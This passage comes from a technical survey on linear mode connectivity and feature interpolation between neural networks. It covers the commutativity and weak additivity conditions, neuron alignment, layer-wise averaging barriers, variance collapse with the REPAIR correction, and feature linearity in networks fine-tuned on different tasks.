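α(1 − α)(W_A H_A + W_B H_B − W_A H_B − W_B H_A) = α(1 − α)(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B)

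We call this the *missing term*. Biases don't contribute to it, because each network adds its bias only once and the interpolated bias is already the average. The factor α(1 − α) is zero at both endpoints and reaches its maximum of ¼ at α = ½, which fits the observation that the loss is usually highest near the midpoint.

Commutativity is the condition that the missing term vanishes in every layer:

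(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0

The name comes from an equivalent form, W_A H_A + W_B H_B = W_A H_B + W_B H_A. Swapping the two layers' inputs does not change the sum of their outputs.

The product can be zero even when neither factor is. Suppose both weight matrices multiply the first entry of a vector by 3, while A multiplies the second entry by 1 and B multiplies it by −1. The difference between the matrices then multiplies the first entry by 0 and the second by 2. If the incoming features are (2, 0) in A and (1, 0) in B, their difference is (1, 0), so the product is zero.

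### Weak additivity and the proof

Let Z_A and Z_B be the two networks' pre-activations in a hidden layer. Weak additivity requires, for every hidden layer and every α,

ReLU(αZ_A + (1 − α)Z_B) = α ReLU(Z_A) + (1 − α) ReLU(Z_B)

If a neuron's pre-activations in the two networks are 4 and 2, both sides equal 3 at the midpoint. If they are −4 and −2, both sides equal 0. But if they are 4 and −2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The equation fails exactly when a neuron's pre-activations have opposite signs in the two networks, so weak additivity holds exactly only if this doesn't happen for any neuron on any image. A neuron may still respond much more strongly in one network than in the other.

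The theorem follows by induction on the layers.

1. All three networks receive the same image. At the first layer H_A = H_B, so the missing term is zero whatever the weights are.

2. If a layer of the interpolated network receives the averaged features, commutativity makes its pre-activations the average of A's and B's.

3. By weak additivity, the ReLU turns these averaged pre-activations into the averaged features. The next layer then receives averaged features, and step 2 applies again.

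The last layer has no ReLU, so commutativity is enough there.

Zhou and colleagues state the theorem for fully connected networks and say that it extends easily to other feed-forward networks. It extends to convolutions because a convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication, and to residual connections because the sum of two averages is the average of the sums. Normalization layers, which the ResNets in the experiments have, fit less well. They multiply the normalized values by a learned scale, so the interpolated network multiplies an interpolated scale by interpolated weights, which creates further cross terms that commutativity doesn't cover.

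### An example with two swapped neurons

Let network A compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) with two hidden neurons, and let B be the same network with its neurons swapped. For the input (3, 1):

| | Hidden features | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Network B | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Average of A's and B's values | (2, 2) | | 2 |
| Midpoint network | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

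For this input, the hidden layer passes the LLFC test exactly at every α, but the output layer fails. The output weights differ by (2, −2) and the features also differ by (2, −2), so the dot product of the differences is 8. A quarter of that is 2, the amount by which the midpoint output falls short. At any α the output is 2(2α − 1)², which equals 2 at both ends and drops to 0 in the middle. Swapping B's neurons back makes both differences zero, so the missing term disappears.

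The example also shows why feature connectivity in a hidden layer is weak evidence that it holds in later layers. The midpoint network's hidden features are exactly the average of the two networks' features, but the two sets of output weights cancel when averaged, so its output is 0 for every input. This is an extreme case of *variance collapse*, the loss of variation in an interpolated network's activations that *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes.

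For the input (3, −1), weak additivity fails too. The hidden pre-activations are (3, −1) in A and (−1, 3) in B, so each neuron is active in only one network. At the midpoint, the averaged features are (1.5, 1.5) and the interpolated network's are (1, 1). These satisfy LLFC with c = 1.5. At α = ¾, the two feature vectors are (2.25, 0.75) and (2, 0). They point in different directions, with a cosine of 0.95, so no value of c works.

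### Do trained networks satisfy weak additivity?

To check both conditions, Zhou and colleagues used a normalized distance:

dist(x, y) = ‖x − y‖² / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

This quantity is 0 for identical vectors. For vectors of equal length, it equals 2(1 − cosine), so it is 2 when they are at a right angle. Unlike the cosine, it also depends on differences in length.

For weak additivity, x and y are the two sides of the equation for one test image and one layer. The paper takes the largest distance between them as α varies along the line, then compares the distribution of these maximum distances over the test images for connected and unconnected pairs. The spawned pairs were fully connected networks on MNIST and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The aligned pairs were fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, and their baseline was the same independently trained pairs before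 alignment. For ResNet-20, the paper measures only the first convolutional layer of each block. It describes the distances for connected pairs as negligible and far below the baseline, but gives numbers only in the charts.

The baseline is essential because the ReLU is almost additive even for unrelated networks. Ito and colleagues proved that the midpoint cosine for independent, normally distributed pre-activations approaches 0.93 as layers get wider. This corresponds to a normalized distance of about 0.16, which is already small, since vectors at a right angle have a distance of 2.

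Ito and colleagues measured cosines above 0.93 in their wide networks without aligning any neurons. Their explanation is that most neurons in a wide trained layer have pre-activations close to zero on nearly every image, and that the few active neurons are mostly different ones in the two networks. If the pre-activations are (4, 0) in A and (0, 6) in B, for example, the ReLU is exactly additive even though no neuron is active in both networks. Weak additivity can therefore hold either because the two networks' neurons agree or because their active neurons barely overlap. It doesn't establish that the networks have similar features, and commutativity distinguishes the two cases better.

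### Do they satisfy commutativity?

Zhou and colleagues tested commutativity by measuring the distance between W_A H_A + W_B H_B and W_A H_B + W_B H_A over the whole test set. They compared it with the distance between the weight matrices W_A and W_B and the distance between the features H_A and H_B. The commutativity distance was negligible compared with the other two for both spawned and aligned pairs. They left out the first layer, where commutativity always holds.

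This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the product of two moderate differences is small even if nothing cancels. In a layer with one weight and one incoming feature, both equal to 1.2 in A and 0.8 in B, the weight distance and the feature distance are both 0.167. The commutativity distance is 0.0064, about 26 times smaller, even though the product of two nonzero numbers is never zero.

Comparing connected networks with unconnected ones is more informative. Zhou and colleagues did this for ResNet-20 and found that the commutativity distance of connected pairs, whether spawned or aligned by weight matching, was negligible compared with that of independently trained pairs. Ito and colleagues later applied the same measure to wide fully connected networks, VGG-11, and ResNet-20. Without alignment, the distances were very large in every layer except the first. So commutativity distinguishes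 connected pairs from unconnected ones, at least for the architectures tested.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a stronger property by running an image through the first layers of network A and passing the resulting features directly to the remaining layers of network B. This is called *stitching*, and researchers normally train an extra layer to translate between the two networks, but Zhou and colleagues used none. Stitching should work well if W_B H_A ≈ W_B H_B, which means that B's next layer responds to A's features much as it does to its own. If this also holds with A and B swapped, commutativity follows.

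| Spawned pair | Errors of A and B | Errors after stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.90% and 1.77% | 1.92% to 2.69% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.87% and 7.10% | 6.88% to 11.84% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.69% and 8.58% | 8.99% to 13.35% |

The ranges cover different positions for the switch from A to B. Zhou and colleagues describe the errors as close to the originals, which is fair for most positions in VGG-16 but not for the worst ones. Switching after the first convolutional layer of VGG-16's third group produces about 70% more mistakes than either original network makes. The two networks' features are therefore largely but not completely interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues report no stitching results for unconnected networks.

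### Why matching neurons helps

After a reordering of B's neurons, the product in the missing term becomes

(W_A − P W_B Qᵀ)(H_A − Q H_B)

where Q is the permutation of the layer below and P is the permutation of the current layer. Weight matching shrinks the left factor and activation matching the right one, and either method would remove the missing term if it brought its factor all the way to zero. This is how Zhou and colleagues explain why two objectives that never look at the loss can both lower the barrier.

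Minimizing the product itself seems better, since it can vanish while both factors stay large. But Q appears in both factors, so the effect of moving one neuron depends on where the others go. In activation matching, each pairing of neurons contributes a fixed amount to the objective, but here the contributions come from pairs of pairings. A planner who assigns factories to sites and pays for the traffic between every two of them faces the same kind of problem, called a *quadratic assignment problem*, which is NP-hard. Zhou and colleagues show that expanding the squared product gives quadratic assignment problems for the individual layers, plus a term that links the permutations of neighbouring layers. They left open how to find such a permutation.

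Approximate solvers can handle problems of this kind at the scale of small image classifiers. In 2026, Ito and colleagues used one to search for permutations that promote a different condition, reciprocal orthogonality, under which each network's weights send the other's features to zero. Their solver replaces the permutation with a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. It repeatedly solves a linear assignment problem to find a direction of improvement, steps in that direction, and rounds the result to a permutation at the end. Their problem for each layer doesn't depend on the next layer's permutation, so they can treat each layer separately. The commutativity problem is harder because it couples the layers.

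### Low-rank weights

A permutation can only reorder neurons, so it isn't obvious that any permutation would nearly satisfy commutativity. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is easier in trained networks because their weight matrices have approximately low rank.

Any matrix is a sum of pieces that each take the component of the input along a direction v, multiply it by a number s, and output the result along a direction u. The numbers s are the *singular values*, and the directions v and u are the right and left *singular vectors*. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix with 512 columns and rank 100 sends 412 independent input directions to zero, so two feature vectors can differ along any of those without affecting the next layer. If W_A and W_B both have low rank, commutativity only requires a permutation that matches the features in the directions the weights use.

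Zhou and colleagues found that a few singular values dominate the weight matrices of networks that weight matching can connect. This is consistent with Ainsworth and colleagues' earlier finding that alignment failed in narrow networks and in networks early in training. A larger fraction of the singular values are large in a standard-width ResNet-20 than in one 32 times as wide. In the wide network, a smooth measure of rank was much lower at the end of training than after one epoch. These results are correlations, because Zhou and colleagues did not vary the rank while keeping width and training time fixed.

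They also give a version of the argument based on low-rank features, in which W_A and W_B act identically on the features of both networks. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, object that if this held in every layer, including the first, both networks would compute the same features at every layer. LLFC would then be trivial, but the measured A–B gaps show that the features differ. The objection doesn't affect the argument from low-rank weights, which allows the features to differ in directions that the next layer ignores.

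### Aligned directions rather than close weights

Ito and colleagues also found that weight matching does not bring two networks much closer together. The table shows means over five pairs. The barriers are increases in test loss at the midpoint, so a negative barrier means the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals.

| Network | Reduction in weight distance | Predicted barrier | Actual barrier |
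|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| VGG-11, 4 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |

Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The aligned networks are still far apart. If two weight vectors of equal length start at right angles, reducing the distance between them by 7% raises their cosine similarity only to about 0.13, and a 20% reduction raises it to about 0.36.

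The predicted barrier comes from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two endpoints. This prediction would be accurate if the endpoints were close together, but for ResNet-20 it is about 45 times too high. So weight matching does not work simply by moving both networks into a region small enough for the loss to be nearly quadratic.

Ito and colleagues explain its success with singular vectors. They found that independently trained networks have almost the same singular values in their hidden layers, so the networks differ mainly in their singular vectors. Reordering neurons can change the directions of these vectors but not the singular values. They then proved that minimizing the weight distance is equivalent to maximizing, summed over layers and over all pairs of singular vectors i from A and j from B,

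s_i s_j · (u_i · P u_j)(v_i · Q v_j)

Here s_i, u_i and v_i belong to A, and s_j, u_j and v_j belong to B. The two dot products measure how well the output and input directions agree, and the product of the singular values weights each term. Agreement between two directions with singular values of 10 counts 100 times as much as agreement between two with singular values of 1. Weight matching therefore favours the *leading* singular vectors, those with the largest singular values.

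The effect was measured with a score that is 1 when all singular vectors coincide and close to 0 for unrelated networks. Before alignment, the score was almost 0. Weight matching raised it, and raised it further when only vectors with singular values above 30% of the largest were counted, but even then it reached only about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Agreement between the averaged network and its two originals was much stronger in fully connected networks, where the score for the leading vectors exceeded 0.8.

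Partial alignment can be enough because, as Ito and colleagues found, the features reaching a hidden layer lie mostly along the leading right singular vectors of its weight matrix. Two layers that agree on these directions produce similar outputs for the inputs they receive, even if their weights differ greatly in other directions.

Weight matching does not bring the factor W_A − W_B close to zero, which corrects one part of Zhou and colleagues' explanation. But commutativity only requires the product to be zero, and the singular-vector account suggests how this can happen. The remaining weight differences may lie mostly in directions along which the features hardly vary, as in the example where the weights differed only in the second entry and the features only in the first. This link is an inference, because Ito and colleagues did not measure the missing term in these experiments. The low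 scores for the convolutional networks also mean that other explanations are possible.

Activation matching gave similar barriers and alignment scores, which suggests that it works for the same reason. The learned permutation, which directly minimizes the loss at the midpoint, reduced the barrier to 0.06 for VGG-11 and 0.12 for ResNet-20, but the distance between the weights stayed practically the same and the alignment scores for the leading vectors were only 0.04 and 0.01. Low loss at the midpoint therefore does not require aligned singular vectors.

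The choice between weight matching and a learned permutation matters when there are three networks. Ito and colleagues aligned networks B and C separately to A, then interpolated between B and C without aligning them to each other. With weight matching, B and C had partly aligned singular vectors and a smaller loss barrier than with the learned permutation. A permutation tuned to the loss between two networks seems to carry over less well to a third.

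### Sufficient, but not necessary

The theorem's two conditions are sufficient for LLFC but not necessary. A small change to the swapped-neuron example gives LLFC without commutativity. Suppose we add a bias of −5 to the output neuron, followed by a ReLU. For the input (3, 1), the neuron's pre-activation is then −3 in both A and B and lies between −5 and −3 everywhere on the line. All the outputs are 0, so LLFC holds at every layer and every α, but the missing term at the midpoint is still 2. In general, a neuron that is off in both networks can have any missing term without violating LLFC, as long as the term doesn't switch the neuron on.

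The definition of LLFC also allows scale factors other than c = 1, the value the theorem gives. If the missing term is proportional to the averaged pre-activations, it changes only their length, apart from the effect of biases in later layers. A large commutativity distance therefore doesn't prove that LLFC fails. Ito and colleagues use such distances as evidence that their wide, unaligned networks lack LLFC, but they describe LLFC as unlikely rather than impossible.

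There is also a gap in the other direction, because trained networks satisfy both conditions only approximately. The steps of the proof still give a bound, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. In any hidden layer, the distance between the interpolated network's features and the averaged features is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the distance in the layer below, multiplied by the largest singular value of the interpolated weight matrix
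- the length of the missing term
- the distance between the two sides of the weak additivity equation

If the largest singular value is 2 in every layer, an error in one layer could grow about 1,000-fold over the next ten. The small interpolation gaps in deep layers show that errors in trained networks stay far below this worst case, but the bound is too loose to explain why. Small violations in each layer do not guarantee approximate LLFC at the output of a deep network, and the evidence for it there still comes from measuring the features directly.

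## Which layers cause the barrier: experiments that average one layer at a time

The interpolation gap measures how far an averaged network's features have drifted at a given layer. It can't show which layer's weights caused the drift, because each layer also receives errors from the layers below it. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested this directly by averaging the weights of one layer at a time, keeping the rest of the network unchanged, and measuring the loss.

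### The layer-wise averaging barrier

Take network A as the host and replace layer i's weights and biases with the midpoint between A's and B's. Every other layer keeps A's weights. The *layer-wise averaging barrier* is

L(A with layer i averaged) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

The same layer can have a very different barrier when B is the host instead of A. Adilova and colleagues mainly measured training loss, tested only the midpoint, and attributed differences of around 2% to the randomness of training.

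They call the absence of such barriers "layer-wise linear mode connectivity". Despite the similar name, this property differs from LLFC, because a test of LLFC averages all the weights and compares every layer's features.

The averaged layer also receives different inputs in the two tests. Inside host A, it receives A's features H_A, so its pre-activations are ½W_A H_A + ½W_B H_A. The missing term from the commutativity condition appears only when a layer with averaged weights receives averaged features, so averaging a single layer can't reveal it. The experiment measures how well A works when half of one layer's output comes from B's weights, which training fitted to B's features rather than A's.

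### Single layers in ResNet-18

Adilova and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They removed batch normalization because it interferes with averaging. The two networks in a pair differed in one of four ways:

- They saw the same training data in different orders.
- They started from different random weights but saw the data in the same order.
- They trained on separate shares of the data with a similar mix of classes.
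- They trained on separate shares with different mixes of classes.

The last two setups imitate federated learning, in which several devices train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages the results. Here the networks trained without averaging, and the barriers were measured every 20 epochs on copies of those networks. In all four setups, averaging the whole networks produced a barrier, but averaging any single layer did not.

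This is most surprising for the pairs with different starting weights. Adilova and colleagues did not align their neurons, so a layer from B should produce something close to noise when it receives A's features. The barrier is probably absent because A can still classify images when one layer's output is half wrong, especially since residual connections carry features around that layer. The lack of a layer-wise barrier is therefore weak evidence that the two networks have similar layers.

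Experiments that replace a whole layer support this reading. When Adilova and colleagues replaced the weights of a single ResNet-18 layer with the other network's, the loss did rise for some layers, mostly those that earlier research had identified as critical to this architecture.

### Averaging layers in groups

Adilova and colleagues tested how many layers must be averaged to produce a barrier. They added layers to the averaged group one at a time, once from the input upwards and once from the output downwards. In both directions, the barrier appeared when the group reached the middle layers. VGG-11 behaved similarly.

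Whether a barrier appears depends on which layers are averaged as well as how many. When layers are added to the average one by one from either end, the barrier appears halfway, which the number of layers alone could explain. Adilova and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging randomly chosen layers and by sliding a window of four, five or seven layers through the network. They also averaged the shallowest and deepest layers together before adding the middle ones, which let them average more layers without a barrier.

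Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, ran a related experiment on independently trained VGG-16 networks, which have 14 layers by their count. They kept the early layers of both networks separate, averaged the features these layers produced, and passed the result through later layers with averaged weights. Without alignment, averaging the last two layers gave 92.9% accuracy, compared with about 91.8% for the original networks. Averaging the last six gave 26%, and averaging the last eight gave 11%, close to random guessing.

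Which layers cause a barrier depends on the learning rate and not on the architecture alone. At a learning rate of 0.05, Adilova and colleagues found barriers in the same middle layers whether or not the networks shared their starting weights. At 0.001, networks with different starting weights also had barriers in their shallow layers.

Knowing which layers cause the barrier also had little practical value in their tests. In a federated learning setup where the classes differed greatly between devices, averaging every layer gave a mean accuracy of 24%, and averaging none gave 92%. Averaging only the middle layers, all but the middle layers, or several other selections gave between 92% and 95%. Adilova and colleagues consider these results nearly identical, since accuracy varied by around 8% between devices.

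### Exceptions in language models

Adilova and colleagues also trained pairs of small GPT-like language models with 12 layers on text from Wikipedia. Most layers had no barrier, but some shallow layers did when the models started from different weights or used a small learning rate. The last layer had a larger barrier, which depended on whether the model shared a matrix between its input and output. Language models often use one matrix both to turn words into vectors and to score possible next words. The last layer's barrier was as high as the whole network's when the models shared this matrix, and less pronounced when they didn't. This may be because averaging a shared matrix disturbs both the input and the output of the network.

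Adilova and colleagues also tested pairs of Pythia models, which are publicly available language models, with the same architecture but different training data. They found substantial last-layer barriers in the smaller models, even though Pythia uses separate matrices for its input embedding and output layer. In the smallest pair, with 70 million parameters per model, the output layer's barrier grew during training to about 9 on their relative scale, while most attention and feed-forward layers stayed below 1. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that single-layer barriers are always insignificant compared with the full model's barrier.

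In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) applied a similar test to larger models, interpolating one block at a time between two related models. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network. Wang recorded the largest rise in loss in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

| Pair | Largest rise for one block | Interpolating all blocks |
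|---|---|---|
| Four base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions | At most 0.006 | No barrier |
| Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version | 2.76 (last block) | Rise of 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its version trained further on code | 9.09 (first block) | Rise of roughly 7 |

None of these pairs shows the ResNet-18 pattern, in which interpolating single layers is harmless but interpolating the whole network is harmful. In each pair, the two interpolations are either both harmless or both harmful. But Wang's measure includes the endpoint of the interpolation, where one model's block has replaced the other's. A large value may therefore mean that the replacement block doesn't work in the other network, even if averaging the two blocks would have been harmless.

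### A network with two weights

Adilova and colleagues illustrate layer-wise averaging with a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. For an input of 1 and a target output of 1, its squared loss is

(1 − w₁w₂)²

Any two weights whose product is 1 give zero loss. For example, A = (2, 0.5) and B = (0.5, 2) compute the same function.

| Network | Weights | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
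| A | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Both weights averaged | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.56 | 0.32 |
| Only w₂ averaged, inside A | (2, 1.25) | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Only w₂ averaged, inside B | (0.5, 1.25) | 0.625 | 0.14 |

Averaging moves w₂ by 0.75 in both networks, but A multiplies this change by 2 and B multiplies it by 0.5. The output errors are 1.5 and 0.375, and since the loss is the squared error, it is sixteen times larger in A than in B. The loss caused by averaging a layer therefore depends on how strongly the rest of the host amplifies the change.

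The example also shows why attributing a barrier to particular layers can be misleading. Starting from A, averaging w₁ raises the loss to 0.14, and then averaging w₂ raises it to 0.32. In the opposite order, averaging w₂ raises the loss to 2.25, and then averaging w₁ lowers it to 0.32. Both orders produce the same final network, but in a cumulative experiment the change in loss attributed to each layer depends on the order.

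Adilova and colleagues proved that in a linear network of any depth, the squared loss is convex along a line that changes only one layer, because the output changes linearly with α and squared error is a convex function of the output. They conclude that such networks have no barriers in layer-wise interpolation. However, their definition of a barrier compares the loss on the line with the losses of A and B, and the line ends at a hybrid with one layer from B and all its other layers from A. In the example, changing w₂ inside A leads from (2, 0.5), with a loss of 0, to (2, 2), with a loss of 9. The midpoint loss of 2.25 is below the average of these two losses, 4.5, as convexity requires, but it is still a large layer-wise barrier under their definition.

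### How harmless changes add up

Even when the loss is convex in each layer's weights, averaging whole networks can still produce a barrier. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of linear networks on MNIST from shared starting weights. With eight layers, the error barrier was 0.06 percentage points with SGD and about 74 points with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They used cross-entropy loss, which is convex in the scores, so the layer-by-layer convexity argument applies with either optimizer.

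A formula from Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, helps explain what single-layer tests leave out. If Δ is the difference between the two networks' weights, and H is the average of the matrices that describe the curvature of the loss at the two endpoints, the midpoint barrier is approximately

⅛ ΔᵀHΔ

Splitting Δ into layers turns this product into one term for each layer and one for each pair of layers, so a 20-layer network has 20 single-layer terms and 190 pair terms. Averaging one layer involves only that layer's own term, while averaging all the layers involves every term. The barrier can therefore be large because many small terms add up, because changes in different layers reinforce each other, or both. The pair terms can also be negative, as in the two-weight example, where averaging the second weight partly undoes the damage from averaging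 the first.

Singh and colleagues found that the formula gave reasonable estimates for spawned ResNet-20 pairs and matched measured layer-wise barriers in ResNet-18 quite closely. It's less reliable for distant networks, such as Ito and colleagues' aligned pairs.

The same accumulation occurs in the features. *FeatCal* (2026) splits the difference between a merged network's features and an original network's features at any layer into two exact parts. One is the local mismatch, which is the change the merged layer would cause if it received the original features, and the other is the difference inherited from earlier layers. At the last layer, the total difference is the sum of the local mismatches from all layers, each transformed by the layers that follow it. This sum has only one term if a single layer has new weights, but if all layers do, each layer contributes a term that passes through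 the altered layers after it.

*Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) uses a similar sum to derive an upper bound on the change in loss. Like the bound on feature distances that follows from Zhou and colleagues' proof, this bound describes a worst case, in which every later layer amplifies the error as much as possible.

Measurements on merged vision transformers show milder growth. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) merged networks fine-tuned on 20 tasks and compared the result with each original. The relative error in the activations grew with depth for every merging method. For the methods whose growth the paper quantifies, the error peaked at 1.65 to 2.08 times its initial value. In *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025) measured how much each layer's inputs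 shifted after the layers before it were merged. The shift increased sharply with depth and was larger in a larger model. To correct for it, they merge the layers in order and recompute the inputs to each layer before merging it.

### Is the direction towards another network special?

Averaging a single layer might be harmless only because it moves the weights a short distance. To test this, Adilova and colleagues moved weights by equal distances in different directions. In pairs of vision transformers trained with different settings, averaging was harmless for almost all layers. But when a layer's weights were moved further in the same direction, the loss rose much more than it did for random changes of the same size, particularly in early attention and feed-forward layers. The loss rose more slowly when the network being modified was in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes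 to the weights matter less.

Another experiment used fully connected networks trained on MNIST. When all layers were changed together, moving towards the average of the two networks raised the loss more than moving in the other directions that were tested. When only one layer was changed, moving towards the average had a noticeable effect for the first layer and almost none for the other three. This fits the idea that the harm comes mostly from changing several layers together.

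Small steps towards another network can even improve accuracy if its neurons are aligned. In ResNet-20 networks 16 times the standard width, Kiss and colleagues found that moving 10% of the way towards an aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Random steps of the same length made no difference, and steps towards unaligned partners lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. Whether moving towards another trained network does harm therefore depends on how well the neurons are aligned and how long the step is.

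### Variance collapse

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that averaging damages deep networks by making their neurons' activations vary less between inputs. They added up the variances of the neurons' activations in each layer and compared the total with that of the original networks. In averaged networks, this variance falls with depth. The swapped-neuron example shows this variance collapse in extreme form. In a fully connected network with 35 layers, the variance had almost disappeared by the last layer, so the activations there were nearly the same for every image. It fell more than tenfold in VGG and in ResNet-50. Each pair of networks had its neurons aligned before averaging, and the collapse was worse without alignment.

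A short calculation explains how it starts. In the first layer, a neuron's pre-activation in the midpoint network is the average of its values X_A and X_B in the originals. If these have equal variance and correlation ρ, then

Var(½X_A + ½X_B) = ½(1 + ρ) · Var(X_A)

If the two neurons are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging preserves all of the variance. Jordan and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.4 after alignment, which leaves 70% of the variance. If the neurons are uncorrelated, only half remains. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the losses tend to compound with depth.

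The cosine doesn't depend on length, so it can't detect a pure loss of scale. If all features shrink to a tenth of their size, LLFC still holds, with c = 10. In the two-weight network, the midpoint output is too large instead. The network's features are single positive numbers, so every cosine is 1 and LLFC holds exactly, but the loss still rises.

Shrinking all the class scores equally wouldn't change the predicted labels, so a loss of scale must reduce accuracy through its effect earlier in the network. Qu and Horvath explain this effect by splitting each layer's activations into an offset, which is the layer's output when the network's input is all zeros, and a remainder that depends on the image. In averaged networks, the image-dependent part shrinks from layer to layer, while the biases of later layers keep adding to the offset. Eventually the offset dominates, and the network gives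 nearly the same output for every image.

Even this more harmful collapse can leave the cosine high. Suppose the averaged features consist of a part of length 3 that is the same for all images and an orthogonal part of length 1 that differs between images. If the interpolated network preserves the common part but shrinks the image-specific part to 0.1, it loses 99% of the variance, yet the cosine is still 0.96 and Zhou and colleagues' length coefficient is 0.91. Subtracting each neuron's mean over all images before computing the coefficient would reveal the collapse by lowering the coefficient to 0.1.

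### Rescaling the averaged network

Jordan and colleagues' remedy, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each selected neuron's pre-activation X in the averaged network so that

mean(X) = α mean(X_A) + (1 − α) mean(X_B)

std(X) = α std(X_A) + (1 − α) std(X_B)

where std is the standard deviation over training images. In convolutional networks, they apply this to each channel, the set of outputs from one filter. About 5,000 images are enough to estimate the statistics, and the correction needs no further training. It can be folded into the existing weights and biases.

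| Aligned pair | Midpoint accuracy before | Midpoint accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, layer normalization, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

For the standard ResNet-50, rescaling reduced the barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points. In fully connected networks on MNIST, a simpler version of the correction kept midpoint accuracy above 90% for up to 27 layers, compared with 6 layers without it. In VGG networks, the barrier increased with depth before rescaling, but was small and roughly the same at every depth afterward.

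The two wide ResNet-20 pairs suggest why Ainsworth and colleagues needed layer normalization to connect their networks. Layer normalization recomputes statistics for every image, which may stop the loss of variance from compounding. Batch normalization uses stored statistics after training, so it can't adjust to the smaller activations. Zhou and colleagues' wide ResNet-20 also used layer normalization, which may have helped keep the averaged network's feature lengths close to those of the original networks.

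Rescaling doesn't replace alignment. Jordan and colleagues found that rescaling unaligned networks worked near the two originals but not near the midpoint. It can restore the strength of a neuron's response, but it can't separate two unrelated responses that averaging has mixed together. The rescaled network also no longer lies on the straight line between the originals, so its high accuracy doesn't demonstrate LMC in the strict sense, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge.

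Qu and Horvath later found that REPAIR lowered midpoint accuracy from 46.5% to 39.1% for VGG-16 networks aligned by activation matching. When they restored only the standard deviation and left out the shift that sets the mean, accuracy rose to 84.7%. They argue that the shift adds back an offset that masks weak image-dependent features. This result conflicts with the small barriers that Jordan and colleagues report for VGG, perhaps because the training or alignment differed. REPAIR remained the better method for networks with residual connections and for ImageNet.

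Qu and Horvath also combined the scale-only correction with keeping the first eight layers of both VGG-16 networks separate. The resulting network reached 92.4% accuracy, slightly above both originals, but had 20% more parameters and needed 67% more computation than a single original network.

*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) constructs a path between two separately trained networks by combining layer-wise moves, further training and a variance correction. Without the layer-wise moves, the path ran into a loss barrier and stopped making progress. Removing the variance correction raised the training loss from 0.04 to around 0.2.

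## Networks fine-tuned on different tasks: features interpolate where the loss does not

Most of the pairs discussed so far learned the same task. Many networks in practical use are instead made by *fine-tuning*, which means training a large pretrained network a little further on a narrower task. People can fine-tune the same pretrained network on different tasks. In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues asked whether LLFC holds between the resulting networks, which start from the same weights, as spawned copies do, but then learn different tasks.

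### Why the loss barrier loses its meaning

The definition of LMC requires two networks with similar loss on the same data. Networks fine-tuned on different tasks rarely meet this requirement, because each does well on its own task and badly on the other. They may not meet it on the pretraining data either, since fine-tuning can make a network forget what it learned before.

One can still compute a barrier on one of the tasks, but the result means little. Suppose A has 5% error on task 1 and B has 85%. The reference value at the midpoint is 45%, so an averaged network with 45% error has a barrier of zero even though it has lost much of A's ability on the task.

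LLFC doesn't depend on labels or losses, so it applies unchanged to these networks. The averaged network's features can interpolate exactly between those of the two networks, whichever one classifies the image correctly.

### Cross-task linearity

Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks have LLFC, and that the scale factor c is close to 1. They call this stronger property *cross-task linearity* (CTL): at every layer and every α, the interpolated network's features approximately equal the averaged features on the data of both tasks. They tested it in four settings:

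| Network | Pretraining | Fine-tuning tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers of 100 neurons | MNIST digits | Digits rotated by 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° or 90° | 6 |
| ResNet-18 | Five classes of CIFAR-100 | Four other groups of five classes | 6 |
| Vision transformers ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 | CLIP (images and captions) | Eight image datasets, including street numbers, traffic signs and satellite photographs | 28 for each size |
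| T5-base, a language model | General text | Six text datasets, including film reviews and news summaries | 15 |

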